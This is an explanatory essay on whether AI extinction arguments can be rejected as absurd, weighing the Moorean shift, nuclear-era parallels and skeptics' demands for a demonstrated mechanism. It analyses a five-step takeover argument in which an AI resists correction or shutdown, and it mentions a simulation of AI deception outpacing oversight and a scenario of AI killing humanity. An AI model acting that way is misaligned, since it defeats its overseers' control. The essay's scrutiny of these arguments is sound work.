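# Would dismissing AI extinction as absurd also have dismissed nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics?

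## Rejecting an argument because its conclusion is absurd

Researchers disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction. Some of those who reject the idea find it absurd and infer that the arguments for it must contain a mistake, without identifying one. Defenders of the arguments answer that anyone reasoning this way would also have dismissed nuclear weapons in 1933 and laboratory-made pandemics before COVID-19. Skeptics reply that physicists had demonstrated how an atomic bomb could work before anyone built one, whereas nobody has demonstrated how AI would kill everyone.

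### The claim and its premises

The AI extinction claim is that the chance of AI causing human extinction is high enough to justify action. People can accept this without thinking extinction is likely. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported some of their estimates in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance above 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on AI, has estimated 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk has given estimates as high as 20%.

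The claim reached a wide public in 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) notes that academics, politicians and philanthropists signed it as well as technology executives. A signature is only weak evidence of what the signer believes. The security technologist Bruce Schneier, who signed, wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023) that he should learn not to sign group statements. He worried about catastrophic risk from AI and robots but expected to see any new security risks coming long before they arrived.

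Swoboda and colleagues describe two routes by which AI might cause extinction. On one of them people do the killing, by accident or on purpose, with AI making it easier to create something like a new pathogen. The other route gets more attention in the literature, and the usual argument for it has roughly five steps:

1. People cannot specify exactly what they want an AI system to do, so its goals will differ somewhat from theirs.
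2. Almost any goal gives a system reason to stay in operation and acquire resources, since both help it reach the goal (the "instrumental convergence" thesis).
3. AI systems may become able to improve themselves, and so come to far exceed human intelligence.
4. When people notice that a system is pursuing the wrong goal and try to correct it or shut it down, it will resist.
5. A system that much more capable than people would win, and they could not regain control.

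The fifth step concludes only that humans lose control. Extinction requires a further premise, and at least one prominent critic thinks the argument fails there.

### Who calls it absurd

The best-known dismissal comes from Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for pioneering work in AI. At a press event in Paris in June 2023 LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, called the idea of AI as a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous", as Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, reported. He gave reasons too. Machines would outsmart people eventually, he said, but not for many years; they would still run in a data center that someone could switch off; and people who found a design unsafe would simply decline to build it. He compared the whole discussion to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone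 had invented one. (That comparison seems to support having no opinion about the safety of future AI at least as well as it supports being relaxed about it.)

Kahn (2023), a reporter who attended the event, took LeCun to have a narrower target. In *Meta’s chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers ‘preposterous’*, Kahn writes that LeCun found it "just preposterous" that people would accidentally build a superintelligence that escapes their control before they realize what has happened. One could agree and still fear a slower loss of control. LeCun's more recent remarks fit this reading less well. In a May 2026 interview for Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he called fears of extinction "extremely destructive" and wrong.

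Similar dismissals followed in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Nathan Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, called Coxon's claim "absolutely preposterous". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, complained of "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies". ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) quoted a post by President Donald Trump saying that AI destroying humanity "is a HOAX". Calling the risk a hoax is a different accusation from calling it absurd, because a hoax requires someone who knows the claim is false, and Marcus thinks that at least some of the companies believe what they say.

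Some objections to AI extinction claims don't appeal to absurdity and could be made against a mundane prediction too. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026), the science writer Philip Ball objects that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate and that journalists have hardly asked where its claims come from.

Even the people who call AI extinction "absurd" or "preposterous" usually give other reasons for rejecting it. LeCun points to the off switch. Marcus says that even if machines were superintelligent and wanted to take over, someone would still have to explain how this would lead to the annihilation of the whole species. He has never seen anyone explain this with sophistication, and he finds the best attempt he knows, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares' book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, unconvincing on this point. Such objections would count against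 the argument even if its conclusion didn't sound absurd. It is harder to say whether the absurdity gives any further reason to reject the argument.

### The Moorean shift

The English philosopher G. E. Moore's defense of common sense provides a respectable case for rejecting an argument because its conclusion is absurd. Moore was responding to philosophical skepticism, the view that nobody knows anything about the world outside their own mind. Skeptics have strong arguments. They might say that knowing something requires being able to rule out that one is dreaming, and that nobody can rule this out, so nobody knows anything about the external world. Philosopher Thomas Kelly's *Common Sense as Evidence* (2008) describes how a follower of Moore would respond. If the skeptic is right, we do not know whether it has ever rained in New Jersey, but we do know that, so the skeptic is wrong.

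This can look like a refusal to engage. Spelled out, the reasoning is as follows:

1. Accept that the argument is valid, meaning that if its premises are all true then its conclusion is true.
2. Compare two levels of confidence: how sure one is that the premises are all true, and how sure one is that the conclusion is false.
3. If one is surer that the conclusion is false, infer that at least one premise is false.

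The Moorean shift is rejecting an argument's premises because one is more confident that its conclusion is false than that its premises are all true. It doesn't require identifying which premise is false.

A numerical example shows what the shift commits a person to. Suppose someone reads the five steps of the AI argument, adds Marcus's missing premise to the last step so that the argument ends in extinction, and finds each step 80% likely. If the steps are independent, the probability that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. (The result is the same if each 80% is the probability of a step given that the earlier ones hold, which suits an argument whose steps build on one another.) Now suppose this person also thinks the chance of extinction from AI is 0.1%. These estimates are inconsistent, because a conclusion that follows from a set of premises is at least as probable as all of the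 premises being true together, so the chance of extinction would have to be at least about 33%.

The person could give up the 0.1% and accept a chance of a third or more. In a Moorean shift, they instead keep the 0.1% and lower their confidence in at least one premise. If four premises stay at 80%, the fifth has to fall to about 0.24%, so the person must think that step is almost certainly false. If the doubt spreads evenly, all five have to fall to about 25%. The person could also compromise by lowering each premise to 60% and raising the conclusion to 8%. These beliefs are consistent, but both changes are large.

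Someone can give each of the five premises a probability of 80% and the conclusion 0.1% only by dropping the assumption that the premises are independent. Each premise has a 20% chance of being false, and those five chances add up to 100%. So if the errors almost never occur together, it is nearly certain that exactly one premise is false, even though each looks plausible by itself. That would be an odd thing to believe about AI in particular, but it describes quite well someone who is sure the argument contains a trick and has no idea where. Dependence can also make the conclusion more likely. If the premises tend to be true or false together, the chance that all five hold could be as high as 80%.

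Rejecting an argument because its conclusion is absurd is not a fallacy. Someone who denies the conclusion of a valid argument must either reject a premise or accept the conclusion after all, and the sensible policy is to give up whichever belief they were least sure of. For example, someone shown a short algebraic "proof" that 1 equals 2 is right to conclude that it contains a mistake, even if they never find the division by zero. Kelly makes the general point that the more credible a belief is, the less credible it is that an argument against it is sound.

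The shift starts from confidence that the conclusion is false, and it cannot supply that confidence. Moore's confidence that he had hands was about as well founded as confidence can be. Kelly separates a "Hard Core" of common sense, which includes the belief that many people have lived on the earth, from convictions that one age takes for granted and the next discards. *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense* disputes the idea that common-sense beliefs, even those in the hard core, start out more plausible than philosophical claims. But even if Moore was right about his hands, "AI will not kill everyone" is a different sort of belief. It is a prediction about machines that nobody has built yet, so confidence in it has to come from something other than direct observation.

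Confidence that AI won't cause extinction plausibly comes from experience with other technologies. LeCun told Axios that there is "nothing qualitatively different" between earlier technological revolutions and this one. If he is right, people have good reason to be confident, because humanity has survived all the earlier ones. But the five-step argument disputes that AI is just another tool, so anyone who uses this premise to reject the argument needs independent support for it.

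Kelly also explains why science overturns common sense more easily than philosophy does. A scientific theory that at first seems almost certainly false can still win acceptance if other people verify its surprising predictions. Suppose someone gives a theory a 0.1% chance of being true, then makes an observation that is a hundred times more likely if the theory is true than if it is false. Their credence should rise to about 9%. A second observation of the same strength, independent of the first, would raise it to about 91%. Theories about whether tables exist never gain support this way, because the world would look the same whether or not tables existed.

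The AI extinction claim can be only partly tested in advance. If its final prediction came true, nobody would be left to use the result. But researchers can check some of the argument's steps beforehand, such as the claim that AI systems will resist correction. So a Moorean who starts with a 0.1% probability of extinction has not settled the question, and should be able to say what evidence about those steps would change that number.

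### The case for using it here

The shift still has a good deal going for it when the subject is AI, especially for people who are not experts.

Errors are easy to miss in a long argument. If each step of a ten-step argument has a 10% chance of containing an unnoticed mistake, the whole argument has only about a 35% chance of containing none. The person checking it tends to be much more confident than that, because they check one step at a time and each seems fine. A conclusion is easier to inspect than the reasoning behind it, and if the conclusion looks badly wrong, that is some evidence of a mistake in the reasoning.

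Laypeople also cannot check the steps of the argument, such as whether a superintelligent system would resist being shut down. A reader who accepted every argument they could not refute would end up believing whoever argued best, including cranks and swindlers. Deferring to the experts is difficult too, because they disagree and many of them have money at stake. In Axios, LeCun advises people to ignore the heads of AI companies, who he says have a "vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell".

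Every prediction of the end of the world whose date has arrived has been wrong. This record is somewhat weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would have survived a correct prediction to count it. LeCun points out that AI researchers also have a poor record, having expected machines to overtake humans much too soon. But that record concerns when powerful AI arrives, and is little evidence of what happens afterwards.

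These are good reasons for a low starting probability, but it is less clear that they justify one low enough to dismiss the argument. Tom Chivers, writing in UnHerd, points out that someone who lacks the knowledge to check Hinton also lacks the knowledge to check LeCun. He likens LeCun's phrase to the physicist Ernest Rutherford's "moonshine" remark about atomic power in 1933. Chivers argues that when eminent experts contradict each other, the right response is uncertainty, and that uncertainty about whether a technology could kill everyone is frightening enough. He thinks it most likely that we don't all die, but he disagrees with people who are confident.

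A further difficulty is that the AI extinction claim is about whether the probability is high enough to act on, and 0.1% might well be. A 0.1% chance of losing all of the roughly eight billion people alive amounts to eight million expected deaths. So the person in the worked example, who used the Moorean shift to keep their estimate at 0.1%, may not have rejected the claim after all. To reject it, they would need a much smaller probability or a principled reason for ignoring small probabilities of enormous harm. Very small probabilities are hard to justify. If one in a hundred of the things a person calls absurd turns out to be true, then something they call absurd has about a 1% chance of being true, however certain they feel that it is false.

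### Two meanings of "absurd"

Whether absurdity is a good reason to reject a claim therefore depends largely on what people mean by "absurd." Sometimes they mean that strong evidence contradicts the claim. A perpetual-motion machine is absurd because it would violate the conservation of energy, which physicists have tested about as thoroughly as any law. At other times people mean that the claim is unlike anything they have known. Someone who has lived only in the tropics might find it absurd that a lake could turn hard enough to walk on. The two kinds of absurdity can feel the same, but people have evidence that bears directly on the claim only in the first case.

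Yudkowsky drew a similar distinction in 2007. He is one of the best-known defenders of the AI extinction claim, but the distinction does not depend on his views about AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* quotes the opening of his answer, which lists three circumstances in which a useful sense of the absurd becomes a bias. In one, a person could calculate the answer from known laws but goes by appearances instead. For example, a rising balloon seems impossible because things fall when released, until one works out the weight of helium. In another, a person ignores good but abstract information, such as the results of a set of studies, because the result sounds wrong. In the remaining case, which matters most for AI, the familiar surface features of a process change over the period in question, so how things have looked up to now is a poor guide. Yudkowsky thought the future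 is usually like this over spans of about fifty years.

His example is the radio pioneer Lee de Forest, who faced a fraud charge in 1913 after his company sold stock on the promise of sending the human voice across the Atlantic. The accusers called de Forest's statements "absurd and deliberately misleading". Engineers sent speech across the Atlantic by radio in 1915. The promise had never violated any law of physics, but the accusers had never come across such a thing.

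Not every strange idea should be taken seriously. LessWrong's *Absurdity heuristic* describes the habit of discarding very untypical claims as normally useful, and nobody has time to investigate everything. But it is hard to know when to stop relying on this habit. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a man who hears about evolution, says that monkeys obviously can't turn into humans, and gives it no more thought. He is clearly wrong, but he is following the same rule that protects other people from nonsense.

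Under the absurdity test, a person rejects a warning if what it predicts is absurd. This is cruder than the Moorean shift because it skips the comparison in the shift's second step. Skipping it does little harm when "absurd" means "contradicted by strong evidence", since that evidence already justifies rejecting the warning. But if "absurd" means "unlike anything I have known", the person is rejecting the warning because it describes something new, and nearly any warning about a new technology could be rejected for that reason.

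Neither LeCun nor Marcus rejects the idea of a machine that thinks better than people, which is presumably the part of the AI extinction claim that many listeners find outlandish. LeCun told his Paris audience there was "no question" that machines would outsmart people in the end, and Marcus says that superintelligence will presumably come eventually. LeCun's doubts begin with whether people would lose control of such a machine, and Marcus's main doubt is whether it could kill every last human. Both are claims about how the world works, which evidence could support or undermine. A reader who repeats LeCun's word "preposterous" because thinking machines seem to belong in films is not rejecting the claim for his reasons.

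## The parity reply: the same rule would have rejected warnings that proved right

Defenders of the AI extinction claim often answer the charge of absurdity with the parity reply: the skeptic's rule, applied in the past, would have rejected warnings that proved right, such as those about nuclear weapons. The reply has four steps:

1. The skeptic rejects the AI extinction claim by applying a rule, such as "reject a warning if what it predicts is absurd".
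2. Someone who applied that rule to an earlier warning, using only the evidence of the time, would have rejected that warning too.
3. The earlier warning proved right.
4. So the rule sometimes leads people to reject warnings that are right, and it cannot settle the AI case by itself.

The conclusion is about the rule, so someone could accept all four steps and still think AI is harmless for another reason.

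Step 3 depends on how one words the earlier warning. The prediction that people would be able to build a bomb that destroys a city proved right in 1945, but the prediction that nuclear war will kill everyone has not. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war among the technological apocalypses that people expected and that never came, along with overpopulation and resource depletion. A skeptic whose rule is to reject predictions that technology will kill everyone has so far made no mistake about nuclear weapons. The parity reply works only against a rule broad enough to have ruled out the bomb itself, as the absurdity test probably is.

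### Russell, Chivers, and Yudkowsky and Soares

Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014) compared fears of an AI takeover to religious belief in an end of days. In a discussion of it on the website Edge, the roboticist Rodney Brooks suggested that machines capable of a takeover were centuries away. The computer scientist Stuart Russell pointed out in his contribution, *Of Myths and Moonshine* (2014), that Rutherford dismissed atomic power on September 11, 1933, and that the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. So an authority can call something impossible only hours before someone sees how to do it.

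Russell then says that none of this proves AI will be the end of the world. He thinks "a convincing argument pointing to a more-than-infinitesimal possibility" is enough, and the one he offers doesn't rely on the history of physics. Suppose a system optimizes an objective that depends on only some of the things it can affect. It will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of them. For example, a system whose only objective is a low heating bill might let the pipes freeze. Russell also grants that many arguments for AI risk are unconvincing, such as those that simply extrapolate the growth of computing power.

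Chivers uses 1933 differently in *AI's 1930s moment* (2025), the essay that likens LeCun to Rutherford. He asks what an educated layperson in the early 1930s should have believed. The radiochemist Frederick Soddy had argued as early as 1909 that splitting atoms could release enormous energy, and H. G. Wells had put the idea into a novel in which planes drop atomic bombs. Rutherford disagreed because experimenters had to fire so many protons to hit a single nucleus that they put in far more energy than they got out. The layperson could not check either man's physics, but could easily pick the expert who already agreed with them. Chivers thinks they should instead have been significantly uncertain, and "a bit scared".

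He says the same about AI, though he doesn't treat the uncertainty as fixed. He notes that today's language models don't seem to be the relentlessly goal-driven systems people pictured a decade ago. A researcher at a large AI company told him that these models had made the researcher much less worried about AI going out of control and more worried about people misusing it.

Yudkowsky and Soares draw a more ambitious lesson in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book. The physicist Enrico Fermi dismissed the chain reaction with "Nuts!" and then, when a colleague pressed him, gave it a 10% chance. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people can sometimes see a drastic technology coming before everyone else does, and that first intuitions about drastic change are often a poor guide, even a great expert's. They still think a possibility of death isn't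 worth thinking about if it is remote enough. They ask what physical argument Fermi had for his low number, and suspect that the idea just felt crazy to him. They also credit him with hearing Szilard out and changing his behavior before the technology existed.

Yudkowsky raised a good objection to this reading of Fermi in his 2013 post *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism*. He conceded that the 10% might have been justifiable, because every route to a bomb may have depended on the earth happening to contain enough uranium-235, the form of uranium that splits most readily. If so, nuclear weapons came close to being impossible.

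The 2025 supplement is less forgiving. Some people defend Fermi by pointing out, for instance, that the earth had never blown up in a natural chain reaction. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that engineers can arrange atoms on purpose, which is a good answer. They also reply that since Fermi was wrong, such defenses only show how easy it is to find plausible arguments against something true. This is less convincing, because Fermi may have had good reasons for his belief even though it turned out to be false.

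### What the history would have to show

Someone who brings up 1933 might be claiming that the skeptic's rule has failed at least once, that it is unreliable for new technologies, or that outsiders should be uncertain when experts split. These claims are easy to confuse, but they need quite different evidence.

A single well-documented case is enough to show that a rule has failed at least once. That conclusion isn't worth much, because it refutes only the claim that the rule never fails, which hardly anyone makes. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, came to this view in 2024 about Russell's Rutherford example, which he had at first liked as a warning against overconfidence. Some people win the lottery, but ticket holders can still be very confident that they will lose.

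The claim that the rule is unreliable for new technologies would matter much more. Arthur C. Clarke's First Law is a popular version of it. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) quotes Clarke on the distinguished but elderly scientist: "When he states that something is impossible, he is very probably wrong." To establish a claim like this, someone would have to collect past warnings regardless of how they turned out, apply the rule to each, and count how many of the rejected ones came true.

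One case cannot supply that count. Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting?*, points out that if Fermi meant 10%, he may have been well calibrated, and the chain reaction may have been the one such event in ten that happens. A single surprise is still some evidence that experts' estimates are too low. Suppose events that experts call 10% likely happen either 10% or 50% of the time. If Fermi's prediction had been picked at random, its failure would favor the 50% hypothesis by five to one. But people retell the story because the prediction failed, so the evidence is much weaker.

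In a comment on *Failures in technology forecasting*, Daniel Kokotajlo defended the use of hand-picked cases, arguing that even these are informative if they come from a small enough set. If there have been only 100 important technological advances, and nuclear weapons and airplanes both took almost the whole world by surprise, then at least 2% of important advances have done so. This seems right, but the failure rate of the absurdity test has to be measured across all the warnings that people have rejected as absurd, and nobody remembers most of those.

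Chivers's conclusion that outsiders should be uncertain when experts split doesn't depend on a failure rate, or even on Soddy having been right. If atomic bombs had turned out to be impossible, a layperson in 1933 still couldn't have known that, and uncertainty would still have been sensible. So Chivers could drop step 3, and the history in his essay is more illustration than evidence.

He needs experts who really disagree about the same question, and outsiders who cannot tell which expert is better placed to answer it. It isn't obvious that Soddy and Rutherford qualify, because one can believe both that atoms hold enormous energy and that firing protons at them is a hopeless way to get it out.

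Dismissive language makes it harder to tell how far experts disagree. Fermi's colleague found out what he meant by "remote" by asking him for a number. One commenter under Aird's post observed that if experts have an incentive to call something "remote" when they privately give it a 10% chance, outsiders can't learn much from what they say. When LeCun calls AI extinction preposterous, he might mean that the chance is 1%, or one in a billion.

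### How to test "would have dismissed"

Step 2 of the parity reply is a historical claim, and people assert it more often than they check it. Checking it would go roughly like this:

1. State the skeptic's rule precisely enough that someone else could apply it.
2. Choose a date.
3. List only what people knew on that date.
4. Apply the rule to the list, and see whether it rejects the warning.

In September 1933, a newspaper reader applying the absurdity test would probably have found it absurd that one bomb might equal 10,000 tons of dynamite, and so rejected the claim. Soddy would not have, because he had spent decades thinking about the energy in atoms. The rule is defective because two people applying it on the same day would reach opposite conclusions.

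Russell's 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* gives a clearer example. One argument he had read or heard at conferences was that machines have never killed millions of people, and therefore never will. The same reasoning would have led someone in 1933 to dismiss the possibility of an atomic bomb, whatever they knew about physics, because no bomb had ever destroyed a city.

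LeCun's remark that people who found a design unsafe would decline to build it is harder to test. As a general rule, it fails, because the United States built the atomic bomb knowing how destructive it would be. But LeCun could fairly reply that the builders wanted a weapon to use on someone else, whereas nobody wants an AI that escapes their own control. If the rule covers only dangers to the builders themselves, the atomic bomb is a poor test of it. This is why the procedure starts by stating the rule exactly.

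A rule's result can also depend on the date. The mechanism test, for example, might have rejected a warning about the atomic bomb in 1933 but accepted it a few years later.

The hardest part is listing only what people knew at the time. Anyone making a list for September 1933 already knows that the chain reaction was the key and will be tempted to put it near the top, although on September 12 only one man had thought of it. They are also likely to leave out sensible considerations that pointed the other way, because nothing came of them. People who sympathize with the skeptics face the opposite temptation. A commenter in the Aird discussion complained that there are too many ways to find a reason not to count a failed prediction as a serious one.

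Yudkowsky's 2013 post proposes excusing a scientist's mistaken pessimism about a technology only if the case for the technology would clearly have been weaker even after people had explored both sides "strictly with contemporary knowledge". That standard seems right, but it is difficult to meet because people exploring both sides today already know the outcome.

A language model trained only on old text might be able to judge past warnings without hindsight. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a language model they trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from before 1931. They measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to the model. Events after the cutoff were more surprising, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s. In principle, a researcher could give such a model the evidence available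 in 1933 and ask it about atomic bombs. But the filter missed some later text, and the model contains some information about World War II, the United Nations and the division of Germany, so hindsight could still affect its answer about whether anyone could have foreseen Hiroshima.

Asking an ordinary chatbot to imagine that it is 1933 would be worse. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) warns that apparent foresight in modern models could be "memorized hindsight", since they have already read about the outcomes. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) cites an argument by Underwood and colleagues that neither prompting a modern model nor training it further removes the anachronisms. Ranke-4B, a family of models listed in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), might be a better tool, because its training-data cutoffs range from 1913 to 1946 and one could see whether the answer changed as the bomb came closer to being built. But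 even a model with no knowledge of later events would mostly reflect how people wrote about the idea at the time, which might differ from what a careful reader of the evidence would have concluded.

### What the reply leaves open

A skeptic can admit that the absurdity test has rejected warnings that proved right and still use it. The test saves people a lot of time, and its mistakes might be rare enough to accept, just as a spam filter is worth having even if it loses one real message in a thousand.

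The parity reply also has a mirror image. Some skeptics argue that people once worried about coffee and were wrong, so people who worry about AI are wrong too. Alexander finds this argument baffling, but he admits that Russell's example could have the same form. Someone who heeds alarming warnings would have heeded some false alarms, and someone who ignores them would have ignored the atomic bomb. To choose between these habits on the basis of history, one would have to know which mistake is more common, and Alexander doubts that anyone has established this. (He adds that the coffee example doesn't even work. Kings and queens feared that coffeehouses would breed revolution, and coffeehouse organizing did contribute to several.)

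Defenders can answer that dismissing a true warning may do far more harm than heeding a false one. Suppose that 1% of the warnings people reject as absurd come true. If precautions would work, taking them is worthwhile in expectation whenever the harm they would prevent is more than 100 times the burden they impose, and human extinction would be a very great harm. But any catastrophe passes this test if somebody imagines it to be large enough. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this problem by refusing to worry about every remote possibility. They therefore need arguments about AI itself to distinguish it from the warnings they ignore.

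The parity reply also doesn't supply a probability of extinction. A skeptic who puts it at 0.1% because the idea seems absurd should trust that feeling less after learning that people wrongly thought the same of atomic bombs. How much less depends on how often such feelings are wrong, which nobody has measured, so the skeptic's estimate might reasonably rise to 0.2% or to 5%. Russell would presumably not mind, since in 2014 he used the history only to win a hearing for his argument. But a chance of one in ten million might count as his "more-than-infinitesimal", and few people would reorganize an industry over a chance that small.

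The reply does not apply to skeptics who never relied on absurdity. Someone making a Moorean shift, for example, can say that in 1933 they would have been only fairly sure that atomic bombs were impossible, and that they are far surer that AI will not kill everyone. The failure of the absurdity test does not refute this comparison, but it does give them a reason to ask how often they have felt that sure and been wrong.

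Defenders usually respond to these other skeptics one at a time, as Russell did in 2019. To those who say that superintelligent AI is too far off to worry about, he replies that if astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. To those who would simply switch the machine off, he replies that a superintelligent machine would anticipate this and take steps to prevent it, as the instrumental convergence thesis implies. He also complains that skeptics have not explained why such machines will "necessarily" remain under human control. That is a lot to ask, though anyone who calls the risk negligible invites the question. These answers are about AI and planning, and their strength does not depend on Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy as "moonshine."

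In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that Yudkowsky and Soares's book lacks empirical evidence. Pointing out that atomic bombs once sounded absurd does not answer this objection. A defender of the book would need to show that demanding evidence would also have led people to dismiss the possibility of an atomic bomb, and that depends on what physicists had already demonstrated.

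## The skeptics' counter: physics had a demonstrated mechanism and AI risk has none

Many skeptics would say they doubt AI extinction because there is neither a tested theory of how it would happen nor an observation of it happening on a small scale. They don't object that it sounds strange, since atomic bombs sounded strange too, so they would say the parity reply doesn't address their objection. They think people who fear AI today have only an argument, without anything like the uranium experiments that people who feared atomic weapons could cite in 1939.

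The evidence about nuclear weapons is now overwhelming, and a commenter in an online debate about AI risk listed some of it. Engineers have set off megaton bombs and measured what the blast does to mock buildings. They have fired intercontinental missiles without live warheads to check that the missiles arm properly and reach their targets. The United States has also destroyed two cities with atomic bombs. The commenter thought warnings about AI had nothing like this behind them, only thousands of pages of argument.

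Skeptics who raise this objection are applying a mechanism test, meaning they reject a warning until someone has demonstrated the process that would cause the harm. This test is better than the absurdity test because anyone in 1939 could look up what physicists had measured, while whether atomic bombs sounded absurd depended on who was listening.

### Four stages of demonstration

The trouble is that "demonstrated" can mean several things. A dangerous process might have reached any of four stages:

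1. People know that the underlying power exists.
2. Someone has conceived a process that would release it, and the process breaks no known law.
3. Researchers have observed each step of the process separately.
4. The whole process has worked.

Atomic energy reached these stages in roughly 1903, 1933, 1939 and 1945. Two people applying the mechanism test to the atomic bomb could therefore have accepted the warning up to 42 years apart, depending on which stage they required.

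Stage 1 is too low a bar, because a one-gram paper clip contains about as much energy as the Nagasaki bomb released and is not dangerous. Stage 4 is too high, because anyone who insisted on seeing a working bomb would have dismissed the danger until three weeks before Hiroshima. A sensible skeptic presumably wants something in between, either a process that someone has worked out or one whose steps researchers have observed.

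With AI, people disagree even about stage 1. Defenders of the AI extinction claim often point out that humans control the fate of chimpanzees, apparently because humans are more intelligent. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reply that people owe their power to technology, since modern humans differ little biologically from ancestors who had far less control over their surroundings. The biological point is true, but it does less to explain the gap between humans and chimpanzees, who have had just as long to invent things. Physicists had an easier time with stage 1 because they could measure the heat that radium gives off.

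### What Andreessen, Cowen and Kaveh ask for

The investor Marc Andreessen made a well-known version of the demand in a June 2023 essay for a16z, the venture capital firm he co-founded. He called the fear of AI killing everyone unscientific and asked, "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" He also asked how anyone would know they were getting into a danger zone. These are good questions, and answers to them would be evidence at stage 3 because they would describe things people could observe before any disaster.

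Andreessen has another argument that would make the answers irrelevant. He thinks the whole idea is a "category error" because AI is not alive, has no goals and will not come alive any more than a toaster will. If he is right, there is no possible process to demonstrate, and the claim fails at stage 2. But the five-step argument only needs a machine that reliably selects actions leading to some outcome, as a chess program selects moves that lead to checkmate, whether or not it is alive. Research could help to settle whether future systems will do this in dangerous ways.

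The demand for falsifiability has more force against people who say that doom is inevitable. Gyges, in *Against Doom & Pause AI* (2026), complains that they have never said what would prove them wrong. Gyges argues that they should have become less confident when it turned out that advanced AI needs far too much electricity to emerge unnoticed in a basement, and that language models grasp human values rather easily. This is a fair complaint about anyone whose confidence rested on the opposite assumptions. But Gyges still thinks AI is dangerous in the way that physics and biology are, perhaps more so, and notes that physical controls are less effective for AI because it has no real equivalent of uranium or smallpox samples.

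On the EconTalk podcast in May 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen asked for a model of AI extinction risk. *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk* quotes him as saying that people worried about COVID or climate change can show their models, which others then test against data. As far as he could tell, nobody had produced one for AI extinction in about twenty years of discussion. Cowen said that no idea should be dismissed, so he was not applying the mechanism test in its strict form. He wanted stage 2 written out in equations, with some data from stage 3. He also thinks the worriers are too willing to give up freedom to reduce an uncertain risk, according to the episode description in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen 2023).

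One reader responded with their own parity argument. Ten million years ago, nobody could have built a model showing that the descendants of chimpanzees might threaten the descendants of ground sloths. The animals lived on different continents, and a sloth could have crushed a chimpanzee in a fight. There was no trend to extrapolate, so a forecaster would have had to speculate about chimpanzees' descendants inventing weapons. The example shows that a danger can be real without a model to demonstrate it, though plenty of imaginary dangers also lack one.

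Other people have tried to supply what Cowen wanted. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* recommends stating the uncertainty as explicit probability distributions, and builds on a similar 2022 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The paper describes a California policy dispute in which a model focused the discussion on specific assumptions, after which 20 of 22 organizations agreed on a plan. Another reader of Cowen's challenge wrote a small simulation in which AI systems at first became better aligned with human aims, then rapidly became worse aligned once their skill at deception exceeded people's ability to oversee them. The reader sent it to Cowen and reported that Cowen agreed it was "cool, but not actual evidence".

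Cowen seems right about this. An epidemic model contains quantities that researchers estimate from case records, such as how many people each patient infects. Most of the corresponding quantities in a model of AI extinction are judgments. Multiplying five premises at 80% each gives 33%, whether or not anyone has evidence for the 80%. Writing out such a model usefully exposes its assumptions but doesn't test them.

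Some of the assumptions, including those about self-improvement, might be measurable. A further comment on Cowen's challenge compares two things that improve themselves. In the computer game Factorio, mining machines produce the materials for more mining machines, so their number grows exponentially until the ore runs out. An optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run more efficiently, can also optimize its own code, but nobody expects runaway improvement from it. The difference is how much each improvement helps with the next. Suppose each round of improvement allows another *r* times as large. If *r* is 0.5, a first gain of 10 points leads to gains of 5, 2.5 and so on, and the total never exceeds 20. If *r* is 1.1, the gains keep growing until some resource runs out.

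A nuclear chain reaction follows the same arithmetic, where *r* is the average number of further splits each split causes. Physicists could measure the quantities that determine *r* before they had a bomb. The commenter wanted someone to attempt this for AI, and sensibly suggested checking whether the resulting model implied that a self-improving AI should have killed everyone in 1982.

In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, the physicist Kaveh (2026) accepts that superintelligent AI is possible and that it could have goals people wouldn't want, but doubts the mechanism by which it would kill everyone. Kaveh says extinction scenarios tend to cover the killing in "two or three vague paragraphs" after tens of thousands of words about computer science. The main example is *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a superintelligent system kills humanity in 2030 because people are in the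 way of its factories and solar panels. Kaveh argues that moving enough material to build a machine civilization would take a long time, and that preparing a coordinated worldwide attack without anyone noticing would be practically impossible.

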